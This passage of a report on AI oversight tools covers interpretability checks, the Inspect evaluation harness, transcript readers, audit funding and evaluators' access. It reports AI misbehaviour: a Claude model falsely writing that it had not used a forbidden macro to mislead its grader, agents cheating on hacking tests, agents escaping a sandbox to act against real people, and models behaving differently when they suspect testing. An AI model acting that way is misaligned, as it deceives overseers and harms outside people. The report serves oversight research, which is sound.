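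Anthropic has used its plain-English descriptions in safety checks on new models. The most convincing case involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, so researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

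In another test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions and a graph like those circuit tracer draws both suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had probably not planned to deceive.

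During training, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro in a script after being told not to, then added a line saying it hadn't. Anyone who read the script could have caught the lie, but the descriptions also suggested a likely motive, because they referred to misleading the task's grader.

The descriptions can also show whether a model suspects it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave better when it does. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations with users. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the figure fell or stayed the same. But the method missed some obvious cases. In a test for blackmail, it detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed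 it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

Anthropic still uses interpretability to assess its models. The system card *Claude Fable 5*, published in June 2026, includes interpretability analyses in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. However, Anthropic's researchers developed these methods, applied them to the company's own models and chose which cases to publish. An outside evaluator could not repeat the work without access to the models' activations.

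### If simpler methods do as well

In the test for underbuilding, *v* is what a user gains over the next best tool, which for an overseer is often a large set of varied prompts. If prompts reveal the same faults as a feature dashboard, the dashboard's *v* is close to zero. The external benefit, *E*, is then close to zero too, because finding the same faults with a dashboard makes the public no safer. In that case, funders are right to spend little on dashboards.

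There is a good deal of evidence for this view. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that maps of features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as detecting lies. AxBench, a Stanford study of steering whose data Neuronpedia itself hosts, is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". AuditBench also supports this view. Dashboards also go out of date quickly, so *T*, the years of use, is small. New models need new labels, and Anthropic's method of describing activations may make much of the labelling unnecessary.

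But overseers worry most about a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test, and prompts are least reliable on such a model. The best prompting tools in AuditBench lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to audit, so they don't solve the problem either. In the auditing game, reading activations revealed a motive that agents without the training data almost never found by other means. The success rate of 12 to 15 percent is too low to rely on, but the result is a reason to keep funding research into new methods, and a much weaker reason to pay for millions more labels.

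AuditBench also suggests a simpler way to improve audits. Text completion was no better than plain conversation until the researchers added a helper model to write the prompts, and then the success rate rose by 23 points. So far, making a simple tool easier to use well has helped the auditing agent more than showing it what happens inside the model it audits.

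## Evaluation harnesses and audit software, how they work and who maintains them

An evaluation harness works on any model that an overseer can send messages to, so outside evaluators can use one without seeing the model's activations. Many use Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released in 2024. The institute also depends on Inspect, which gives it good reason to keep funding the software. Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, has been harder to fund, even though two governments use it.

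### One test of an AI agent

An evaluator who wants to know how well an AI agent can break into computer systems could use a "capture the flag" test. The agent has to find a secret piece of text, the flag, by exploiting a weakness such as a guessable password on an encrypted file.

She starts with a set of 100 puzzles, each with instructions, some files and the correct flag. Next she needs a solver, which is Inspect's term for the code that drives the model. The solver sends the model the instructions and a description of the commands it can run. If the model replies with a command to list the files in a folder, the solver runs the command, sends back the list and prompts it for the next step. This continues until the model submits a flag or reaches a limit of, say, 50 steps.

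The commands run in a sandbox, a simulated computer closed off from the evaluator's machine and usually from the internet. Each puzzle gets a fresh sandbox, so an agent that deletes a file in one puzzle doesn't affect the next.

When the agent finishes, the scorer compares its answer with the correct flag. Other tests take more judgment to score. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah leaves, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The model may reason at length before it answers "pantry", so a second model reads the reply and decides whether it is right.

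The harness saves every message, command and result in a log. The evaluator can open the log in a viewer, which shows the overall score and lets her read any attempt step by step.

The sandbox is probably the hardest of these parts to get right. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Later that year the institute disclosed a more serious failure, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking skills. The test environment had evidently let them reach the outside world. By 1 October the institute had tightened security, but it said work remained.

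### How a faulty harness changes the score

Suppose 12 of the 100 puzzles require a certain decryption program, and the evaluator forgets to install it in the sandbox. The agent solves 60 of the other 88 puzzles and would have solved 9 of those 12 with the program, so it scores 60 percent instead of 69. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 65 percent, it will release this model without them.

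Running the test again would not reveal the mistake, because the same program would be missing every time. A fault can also raise a score. If the evaluator leaves the list of flags in a folder the agent can read, an agent that finds it can get every puzzle right without breaking into anything.

Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* gives an example from InterCode, a set of tests in which agents work by running commands. Agents tried to use software packages that were missing from their environment, and adding the packages improved the score. OpenAI found worse flaws in SWE-bench, a popular coding test, which had rejected many correct solutions because of broken environments and incorrect checks. OpenAI paid software engineers to remove the faulty problems, which took months and produced SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI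 said this version had lost its value too. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the checks that OpenAI examined still rejected correct solutions.

Even a harness with no faults can give a misleading score if the evaluator chooses the wrong settings. Most evaluators limit how much computing power an agent may use on a task. A low limit saves money but can make a dangerous model look safe. In 2026 UK AISI found that raising the limit changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast AI seemed to be progressing.

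### Why Apollo Research gave up its own harness

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, spent about a year developing its own harness and ran tens of thousands of test samples on it. It then tried Inspect for three months and decided to switch.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against replacing Apollo's in-house harness with Inspect. The in-house harness was simpler because it only had to do what Apollo needed, and Apollo's engineers could add features without asking anyone. They also disagreed with some of Inspect's design, such as its lack of automatic checks that each part of the program received the right type of data. Moving the existing tests to Inspect could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

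Every evaluation group was separately solving the same problems, such as building secure sandboxes, which Apollo thought was wasteful. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used different software. If everyone used Inspect, they could swap tests and compare code. Apollo therefore expected Inspect to become more useful as more groups adopted it, the same network effect that helped the Web.

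It also helped that Inspect's maintainers often answered complicated questions within minutes or hours and delivered many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo concluded that the team would maintain the software for at least a few years. A group that gives up its own harness needs that assurance because switching back would take a lot of work.

The UK AI Security Institute later quoted Apollo as switching to Inspect for "features which would take us months to build ourselves", namely secure sandboxes and interpretability tools. In its own post, Apollo said it expected Inspect to add those features. In the trial, Apollo had found only that Inspect could already do what it needed, had problems that looked fixable, and offered some extras, such as web browsing for agents.

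Even so, the decision is good evidence that Inspect was worth using, because Apollo was an expert user with a working alternative and still spent weeks switching to save months of effort. But because Inspect was free, the switch doesn't show how much Apollo would have paid for it, or whether all such groups together would have paid enough to cover the cost of building it.

Other evaluators also use and extend Inspect. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has built an open-source platform for running Inspect evaluations in the cloud. Mischa Spiegelmock of METR told the institute that Inspect was "absolutely central" to its evaluations and that METR contributes code to support larger and more complex ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also runs its evaluations on Inspect.

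### Who maintains Inspect

A company that sold Inspect would have had few customers, since only a small number of organisations test AI models for dangerous abilities. The British government paid for it because its AI Safety Institute needed a harness for its own work and ministers wanted Britain to have influence over AI safety. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, as saying that releasing Inspect put British ingenuity "at the heart of the global effort to make AI safe". Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) calls it the first government-backed tool of its kind. Inspect's licence lets companies sell products based on the code.

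JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and led its development at the institute, has since founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software. The institute and Meridian now seem to share responsibility for Inspect. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the page for a version released on 26 September 2026, still names the institute as author, while Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools.

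Anthropic mentions Inspect because it handed Petri, one of its own tools, to Meridian in May 2026. Petri supplied test conversations to the auditing agent in AuditBench. In Petri, one model plays the auditor and puts the target model through a range of simulated situations, while another scores the target's behaviour. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic gave Petri away so that people would regard its results as neutral, which is sensible because a competitor might not trust a test that Anthropic controls. Anthropic still uses Petri heavily, so it has more reason to care about the program's upkeep than OpenAI had with Transformer Debugger.

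Inspect accepts extensions, so someone with an idea for a better way to read test results can add it without rebuilding the rest of the software. Matuschak found this difficult to do with Photoshop and experimental reading programs. UK AISI keeps a list of Inspect extensions, including some from Meridian, Anthropic, Hugging Face and several smaller groups.

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code, but some of that work was done for little pay. Duong, in *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, estimated that replacing his industry salary would take about $15,000 a month. He worked for seven months, five of them unpaid, and received two $10,000 grants from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Seven months at his industry rate would have cost $105,000, so he in effect donated $85,000. In that time the maintainers of Inspect and its companion projects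 accepted 56 of his changes, and Meridian based two of its packages partly on his work. But the projects can't plan around an engineer who might have to take another job the following month.

In June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to everything else an evaluation team needs. It has five layers:

- Evaluate covers Inspect itself and how to make results reproducible.
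- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger barriers for riskier tests.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they test, and lets an organisation keep track of what its staff send and spend.
- Run provides researchers' computers, data and processing power.
- Scale covers supercomputers for the largest models that anyone can download.

The institute says that this work is "rarely documented" and that every serious evaluation team has had to do it from scratch. A new institute in another country could use the Playbook to avoid repeating some of that work, but it would still have to hire engineers and pay for computers, which probably cost far more than the instructions are worth.

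### Inspect Evals and a $50,000 gap

Inspect Evals is a collection of published tests adapted to run in Inspect. In September 2025 it had more than 90 tests, covering subjects such as hacking, AI research and general knowledge. Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, managed the collection under contract to UK AISI, and listed the research organisation RAND, METR and the US government's CAISI among the collection's other users. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on the one in Inspect Evals.

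Most of the work was maintenance. Researchers usually write a test for a single paper and have little reason to maintain it after the paper is published. Arcadia's engineers checked the code that volunteers sent in, fixed bugs and answered users' questions. They also had to deal with changes in other people's software, such as a new version of a Hugging Face package that stopped some tests from working. Arcadia warned that such changes could also alter a test's behavior without anyone noticing, which is worse because the test still produces a score.

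In September 2025 Arcadia asked users what was wrong with the test collection, and six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI replied in detail. Users didn't fully trust the tests, so they rechecked them. They wanted to change a test's settings without editing its code, and they had trouble running hundreds of copies at once. Some were using the tests to examine new models before release, a use the original developers had never planned for.

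Arcadia had asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. AISI's budget was tight, and a new requirement to include value-added tax used up part of the contract. The institute offered £53,000 for September to November, enough for only 1.2 staff. Arcadia calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to answer most requests within three days, but it expected to have less than 45.

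It therefore asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, and got all of it. Hobbhahn gave $10,000. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000, although he said evaluations were not his field. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars".

With the donations, Arcadia had about £90,000 to fund three staff on Inspect Evals for three months, a rate of £360,000 a year. By February 2026, UK AISI and its partners had put together £27 million for alignment research, enough to fund a team of that size for 75 years at the same rate.

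The duplicated checking gives some idea of what the missing money was worth. Suppose ten organisations each spent 100 hours over those three months checking the tests, and an hour of staff time cost £60. The checking would have cost £60,000, compared with about £37,000 for the donations. If better maintenance had removed two-thirds of the checking, it would have saved £40,000 and paid for itself, before counting any benefit to the public. Each organisation could have contributed £3,700 and saved £4,000, though it would have gained more by letting the others pay.

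This is one of the clearest cases of underfunding among the oversight tools, because the users are known and had specific complaints. But almost all the evidence comes from a funding application, including the praise, which Arcadia requested from users for that purpose. Some of the trouble also came from the project's design. As the collection grew to more than 120 tests, the maintainers found that keeping them all in one package was "not sustainable". Two tests might need different versions of the same software, so fixing one could break the other. Strict checks improved quality but drove contributors away.

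Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the solution. Since 8 May 2026, developers of new tests have kept the code themselves and submitted a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals lists each test with instructions for running it and some information about its quality. This reduces the maintainers' work without new funding, but users have to rely on each developer to fix bugs. Many developers will probably lose interest, as they did before the collection existed.

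The project has also changed hands. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) names Generality Labs, a London non-profit, as the maintainer in September 2026. The project now accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the logs. Reviewing outsiders' code had taken up a growing share of the maintainers' time. The rule should help them keep up, but it makes it harder for newcomers to start contributing as Duong did.

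### Reading the logs

A harness's log is useful only if somebody reads it. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 transcripts, the step-by-step records of agents' attempts. Many were dozens of pages long. If they averaged 30 pages and a person took two minutes per page, reading them all would take 6,390 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work. The analysis found that some agents refused to do the task and some had trouble using their tools. In both cases, a low score would be weak evidence of what the model could do.

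Evaluators now use language models to do most of this reading. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, makes Docent, which summarises transcripts, groups similar ones and lets people search them. UK AISI and Meridian built Inspect Scout. The evaluator writes a question, such as whether a fault in the environment stopped the agent from finishing, and a model answers it for every transcript. Scout can also search for particular words without using a model.

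The reading model makes mistakes, so Meridian Labs recommends that users of its *Inspect Scout* compare the model's answers with human labels on some of the transcripts. This check is especially important when faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a fault, and the model catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 18 real faults and 49 false ones, so almost three-quarters of its flags are wrong. The model still saves the evaluator a lot of reading, because she has to check only 67 transcripts instead of 1,000. But if she counted every flag as a real fault, she would report more than three times as many faults as there were.

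These tools have already changed how public bodies test AI. An agent cheats when it passes a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. CAISI had too many transcripts to check for cheating by hand, so it built a search tool on Inspect that uses language models to review them. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A harness that records only passes and failures would have counted some of those attempts as skill. UK AISI has since released another free program, Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretations against the transcript.

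Developers use similar software to monitor their agents as they work. In 2026, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Transluce depends on donations and is seeking much more money than Inspect Evals did. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* sets a one-year target of $11 million, including $2 million through Manifund. The money would pay for Docent, its transcript reader, as well as new evaluation platforms and research on risks such as manipulation and harm to children. Because the target covers all of this work, it doesn't show the cost of maintaining a transcript reader, and a donor who only wanted better transcript tools might do more good with a smaller, more specific grant.

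Businesses also need to read transcripts. A company whose customer service agent keeps giving wrong refunds can buy software, such as LangSmith or W&B Weave, to find out why. The company benefits directly when its agent improves, so a market for such tools can exist without donors. Overseers can use some of the same features, such as searching for failed commands, and can import the records these products save into Scout. But overseers also need features that most businesses don't, such as a way to find out whether an agent suspects it is being tested, and sellers have less reason to build features for so few customers.

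### What auditors of everyday AI systems lack

Inspect was designed for people who can run tests on a model directly. Many auditors examine systems already in use, such as a program that ranks job applicants or recommends videos, and often from outside the company. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them, at 24 organisations in North America and Europe. They also sorted 390 tools by the stage of an audit they serve:

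| Stage | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Advocating for change | 13 |
| Giving auditors access to models and data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, apparently because some tools serve more than one stage. ICML's *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which summarizes a 2025 talk on the survey, gives the total as over 400 and repeats the survey's main conclusion that audit tools focus too narrowly on evaluation.

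Most of the standards tools are documents, including 75 statements of principles and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments. Only 8 percent come with any code or data. So almost half of the tools on the list are there mainly because documents are easy to write. Despite the number of standards, auditors complained that they were too vague or covered little besides fairness. In an earlier survey of 152 auditors, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, 62 percent used existing tools but only 7 percent followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

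A small number of tools doesn't always mean auditors need more. Auditors can communicate results with a word processor and an ordinary charting program, so having only two special tools for this may matter little. A single good database of AI accidents may be more useful than ten poor ones. The interviews are better evidence of what is missing, although the researchers found their interviewees partly through personal contacts. They searched for tools mainly in English and finished collecting them in September 2023. Inspect came out after that, so the survey can't show whether auditors have benefited from the newer harnesses.

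The auditors complained most about access to data. When a company refuses to provide it, they often write a scraper, a program that visits a website repeatedly and copies what it shows. A journalist could use one to compare the job advertisements shown to two accounts that differ only in age. Free tools such as Selenium, which controls a web browser automatically, help with this. But an auditor usually has to adapt a scraper to each site, and it breaks when the site changes, just as the labels on a model's features become outdated when someone else changes the model. One journalist described "a huge amount" of work to keep scrapers going.

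Official access is more convenient but gives the company more control. Companies built three-quarters of the tools for access to models and data, compared with 19 percent of the tools for collecting data independently. Interviewees said companies often left out details such as how they sampled the data or which version of a model it came from. Some companies ask auditors to explain their plans in advance, which gives the companies time to hide a problem. Reddit and Twitter began charging for data that researchers relied on, partly because AI developers were copying it to train models.

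One interviewee wanted an "inspectability API", a standard connection that every platform would have to offer so that researchers could test the platform with different user profiles and locations. Engineers could build most of this with existing methods, but platforms have little reason to help outsiders find their faults. Another auditor, a journalist, preferred to study a system's results from outside and called inside access "a trap", because a company can limit what auditors see.

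## Which of these causes apply to AI oversight tools

The causes that held back earlier expert tools affect AI oversight tools differently depending on who uses them. A safety researcher at an AI company can study a model's activations, and her employer gains when she fixes a fault. An outside evaluator often sees only the model's answers, and a regulator may examine a given model just a few times a year. Oversight tools also have some problems and advantages that NLS and Lisp machines did not have.

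### Counting the users

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its author estimated the size of each organisation from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. Many of these people do theory or advocacy and would never run an oversight tool. The table covers some of the most likely users. Its last column gives the cost per person if the $12 million tool in the opening example were split among twice the number counted.

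| Users | Counted | Doubled | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 90 | 180 | $67,000 |
| Outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UK AISI, CAISI) | 125 | 250 | $48,000 |
| Regulator (the EU's AI Office) | 50 | 100 | $120,000 |
| All three | 265 | 530 | $23,000 |

UK AISI and CAISI are government bodies that test models but don't regulate them. The doubling is a rough correction. The 2025 analysis raised its author's earlier figures for past years, and a commenter inferred from this that the true total could be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current estimate, though part of the increase came from a change of method. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts UK AISI's technical staff at over 100, twice the figure used here, and estimates that only a few hundred people work on outside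 safety evaluation of the most advanced models.

In the opening example, no user would pay more than $20,000. At that price, 530 users would bring in $10.6 million, so a seller would lose $1.4 million. The tool would still be worth building if everyone else together gained more than $1.4 million from it, which is a small amount for a tool that finds serious faults other methods miss.

### The old causes, user by user

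| Cause | Developer's staff | Outside evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning cost | Weak: they use the tool every day | Moderate: they must learn it before a short test begins | Strong: they use it rarely |
| Small market | Weak: one company can pay for its own tool | Strong: few buyers, mostly funded by grants or governments | Strong, unless taxes pay |
| Network effects | Weak: the tool works without outsiders | Moderate: shared tests need a shared harness | Moderate: comparing companies needs common formats |
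| Free copying | Weak: the company doesn't sell the tool | Weak for free tools, stronger for start-ups | Weak: the regulator doesn't sell the tool |
| Invisible benefit | Moderate: they see bugs fixed | Strong: a clean result proves little | Strong: success is an accident that never happens |

These ratings are judgments, since nobody has measured the causes separately. How much the learning cost matters depends mostly on how often people use the tool. Suppose learning it takes $10,000 worth of time and each day of use then saves $500. A researcher at an AI developer who uses it every working day recovers the cost in 20 working days. A regulator who uses it ten days a year needs two years, and by then the models will have changed.

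Network effects now help oversight tools as much as they hurt them. Evaluators benefit from sharing the Inspect harness, but that shared use would make it hard for a better harness to replace it. Free copying is the least important cause here, because most oversight tools are already free and their makers want others to copy them.

Of the five causes, the invisible benefit is the most serious for outsiders. Brundage and colleagues note that many industries got rigorous outside checks only after disasters. The United States, for example, did not require drug makers to seek approval before selling a new medicine until after a sulfanilamide product killed more than 100 people in 1937.

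### Tools that developers keep to themselves

Symbolics had to find customers for its machines, but an AI developer can build a tool just for its own staff and recover the cost if the tool improves its product. For example, Anthropic used plain-English descriptions of activations to help trace why a model answered English questions in Russian.

A developer has the most reason to build tools for faults like this one, which annoy customers. It has less reason to look for faults that would mainly harm people other than its customers, though it may fear a scandal and its staff may care about the risk. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at under 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1 percent at one of them.

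Some of these tools never leave the company that built them. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the specialised tools, computing budget and staff that developers have. *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, an essay on the politics of interpretability, argues that outsiders end up with a shallower view of a model than insiders. Researchers who can't see inside a model drop the questions that require such access. The essay also objects that the companies with the best view have the strongest reason to show that their models are understandable and safe, but it doesn't accuse them of inventing results.

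A tool that exists but stays private is not underbuilt, because somebody has already paid the fixed cost. Sharing it would still take work, as Neuronpedia's team found with its own code. A company may also have good reasons to keep a tool private, since the details of a safety filter could help people get around it.

Outsiders who use a developer's tool may miss whatever the tool misses. They can instead test the tool itself, as METR did with the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

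### When the company under inspection controls the inspection

AI developers have more say over their inspections than airlines have over flight recorders. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that developers can influence an evaluation's timing and scope and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may lose access to its next model. A civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that "the only people who get let in" are usually willing to say nice things about the technology.

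Evaluators also depend partly on AI companies for money and supplies. Their funding comes from philanthropy and payments from AI companies, and METR says that companies it has assessed have also given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is sensible, but Anthropic both wrote it and chose its own evaluators.

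Developers also influence the tests. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, point out that the companies that sell AI help design and promote evaluations. People use these evaluations to market AI, govern it, and argue for or against regulating it. A developer can therefore gain more from a test that gives a reassuring score than from one that reveals a fault the developer can't fix. Outsiders have little reason to build tools that need access they don't expect to get.

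It is hard to prove that this pressure has changed a particular finding, because a softened report can look the same as an honest one. Some reviews have been quite thorough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where this private evidence affected its conclusions, so that readers could see how much they had to take on trust.

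### Tools with short lives

An oversight tool can stop working when the model changes, whereas a text editor from 1985 still edits text. In the opening example, a user gains $30,000 over the tool's life and spends $10,000 learning it. If the tool was meant to last three years but a new model makes it useless after one, the gain falls to $10,000. That only covers the cost of learning, so the user has no reason to adopt the tool even if it is free.

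A harness can be used on many successive models, while a dictionary of features applies to only one, so funders can expect more years of use from the harness. But even a harness's results go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Companies sometimes update a model in the middle of an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator.

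A test can also stop being useful because models learn to recognise it. It would still produce a score, but the score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need to look inside such models, which creates a need for interpretability tools despite their mixed record so far.

### Building a tool for ten people

AI coding agents reduce the fixed cost, *F*, which may help small groups of experts more than any increase in their numbers. Suppose ten evaluators would each gain $5,000, or $50,000 in total, from a program that compares two models' transcripts side by side. If an engineer needs three months to write it, the program costs $60,000 and isn't worth building. If an agent cuts her work to eight days, the cost falls to about $8,000, roughly a sixth of what the program is worth.

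The evidence for savings this large is mostly anecdotal. Matuschak's estimate that he builds prototypes ten times as fast with AI is one designer's impression, and such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. They were working on large projects they knew well, and agents have improved a great deal since. A small new program is a much easier job for an agent, so the saving there is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

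Easier programming helps less if the new tool can't connect to existing software. Geoffrey Litt and colleagues at Ink & Switch, an independent research lab, made this argument in *Malleable software* (2025). They welcome AI coding as a step towards letting people reshape the software they use. But most applications are closed, so a user who wants one small change often has to build a separate program and move data back and forth. An evaluator can ask an agent to add a transcript viewer to Inspect, which accepts extensions, but not to a developer's private monitoring system.

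Agents also don't remove the cost of running a tool on a large model or the need for someone to check that the tool is correct. If a home-made audit tool has errors like those that Neuronpedia's team found in other programs, its ten users could pass a dangerous model. If every group writes its own tool, fewer people will check each one for errors, and the groups' results will be harder to compare.

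### When AI agents operate the tools

AI agents increasingly use oversight tools as well as write them. An agent can read a manual in seconds, which might remove the learning burden that Engelbart's customers complained about. But agents are sensitive to how a tool presents information.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) showed that a language model can repair more software faults when it uses commands designed for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, fixed 11 percent of 300 faults in real software with an ordinary command line and 18 percent with the specially designed commands. One of these commands was an editor that rejected changes containing syntax errors. Without that check, the success rate fell to 15 percent.

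Copying a human interface could make the agent perform worse. When the researchers gave it a search tool that showed one match at a time, as many programmers' editors do, it fixed 12 percent of the faults, compared with 15.7 percent when it had no special search tool. The agent tended to go through every match until it had used up its budget, whereas a person would have stopped and tried a narrower search. It did best when the tool returned a short list of the files that contained matches.

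Better models have made some of this design work unnecessary. In 2025 the same team released mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code that gave a newer model only a command line, and it solved 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The two results come from different sets of problems, but they suggest that carefully designed commands may also go out of date quickly.

Auditing may be harder for agents than repairing code, because a repair either passes its tests or fails, while an auditor has to interpret evidence. The agent in AuditBench sometimes misinterpreted good evidence.

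The main objection to leaving the tools to agents is that people must still understand and check the results. If agents write 200 audit reports a week and a person needs half an hour to check each one, the checking takes 100 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. The checkers also need to know the tools well enough to notice when an agent has misread their output, so they still have to do some of the learning. A regulator who acts on a report may have to defend it in court against a company that knows the model far better.

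Audits have no equivalent of the small checker that lets people trust a long machine-written proof. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors will eventually have to rule out deception by AI systems as well as by people. In January 2026 they thought models capable of very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit were at least a few months away. An overseer who uses one AI model to audit another has to consider the risk that either model is deceptive.

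So agents probably make oversight tools easier to use without making human experts unnecessary. Experts would spend less time learning commands and more time judging evidence. Toolmakers could help by having agents link each conclusion to the transcript or measurement that supports it.

### Whether outsiders lack software or access

On a rival diagnosis, outsiders' main problem is a lack of access to models, data and time, and better software would change little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

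- With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and may let the evaluator retrain it on chosen examples.
- White-box access lets the evaluator examine and change everything inside the model.

Researchers have found that evaluators are often restricted to black-box access and have days rather than weeks to work. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

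Faster software can't always make up for a short evaluation window. Suppose an evaluation takes 12 working days: four to adapt the tests, three to run them and five to read the transcripts. Software that halved every stage would cut this to six days, still too long for a five-day window. A 20-day window would leave eight days for repeating failed tests, even with the old software.

The auditing game supports the rival diagnosis too, because agents with access to the right training data often needed only a simple text search to win. Yet Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, see a model's training data. Two of the best tools in AuditBench, prefilling and text completion, also need access that many companies' public interfaces don't allow.

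Many of the people making this diagnosis work for evaluators, who naturally want more access, but they also know what they lack, and their complaints are specific. Several developers have since given evaluators more access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, along with the models' unedited written reasoning and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that METR would publish its results.

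On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same level of access. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's offer.

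More access doesn't guarantee a useful evaluation, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo had a chance to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release but gave no formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the experiments Apollo needed would have taken a significant amount of time to develop. Apollo was short of time and had no ready-made method. If someone had already built and tested one, the time available might have been enough.

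Developers also have reasons to limit access, some of which better software could address. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to work out details of its design, such as its size. In principle, a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't look into, could run an evaluator's tests without exposing either side's secrets. Researchers have tried this with a small language model, but the method is still too inefficient for the largest models and requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

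Companies can already give outsiders access without secure software by using confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, as other industries do. The access METR received in 2026 shows that a company can do this for an evaluator it trusts. Time and working methods now matter more to that evaluator than secure software does. Access is still the main obstacle for the many outsiders whom companies don't trust. Secure software could help them most, but companies have little reason to pay for a tool that gives their critics access.

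## Paying to build the tools

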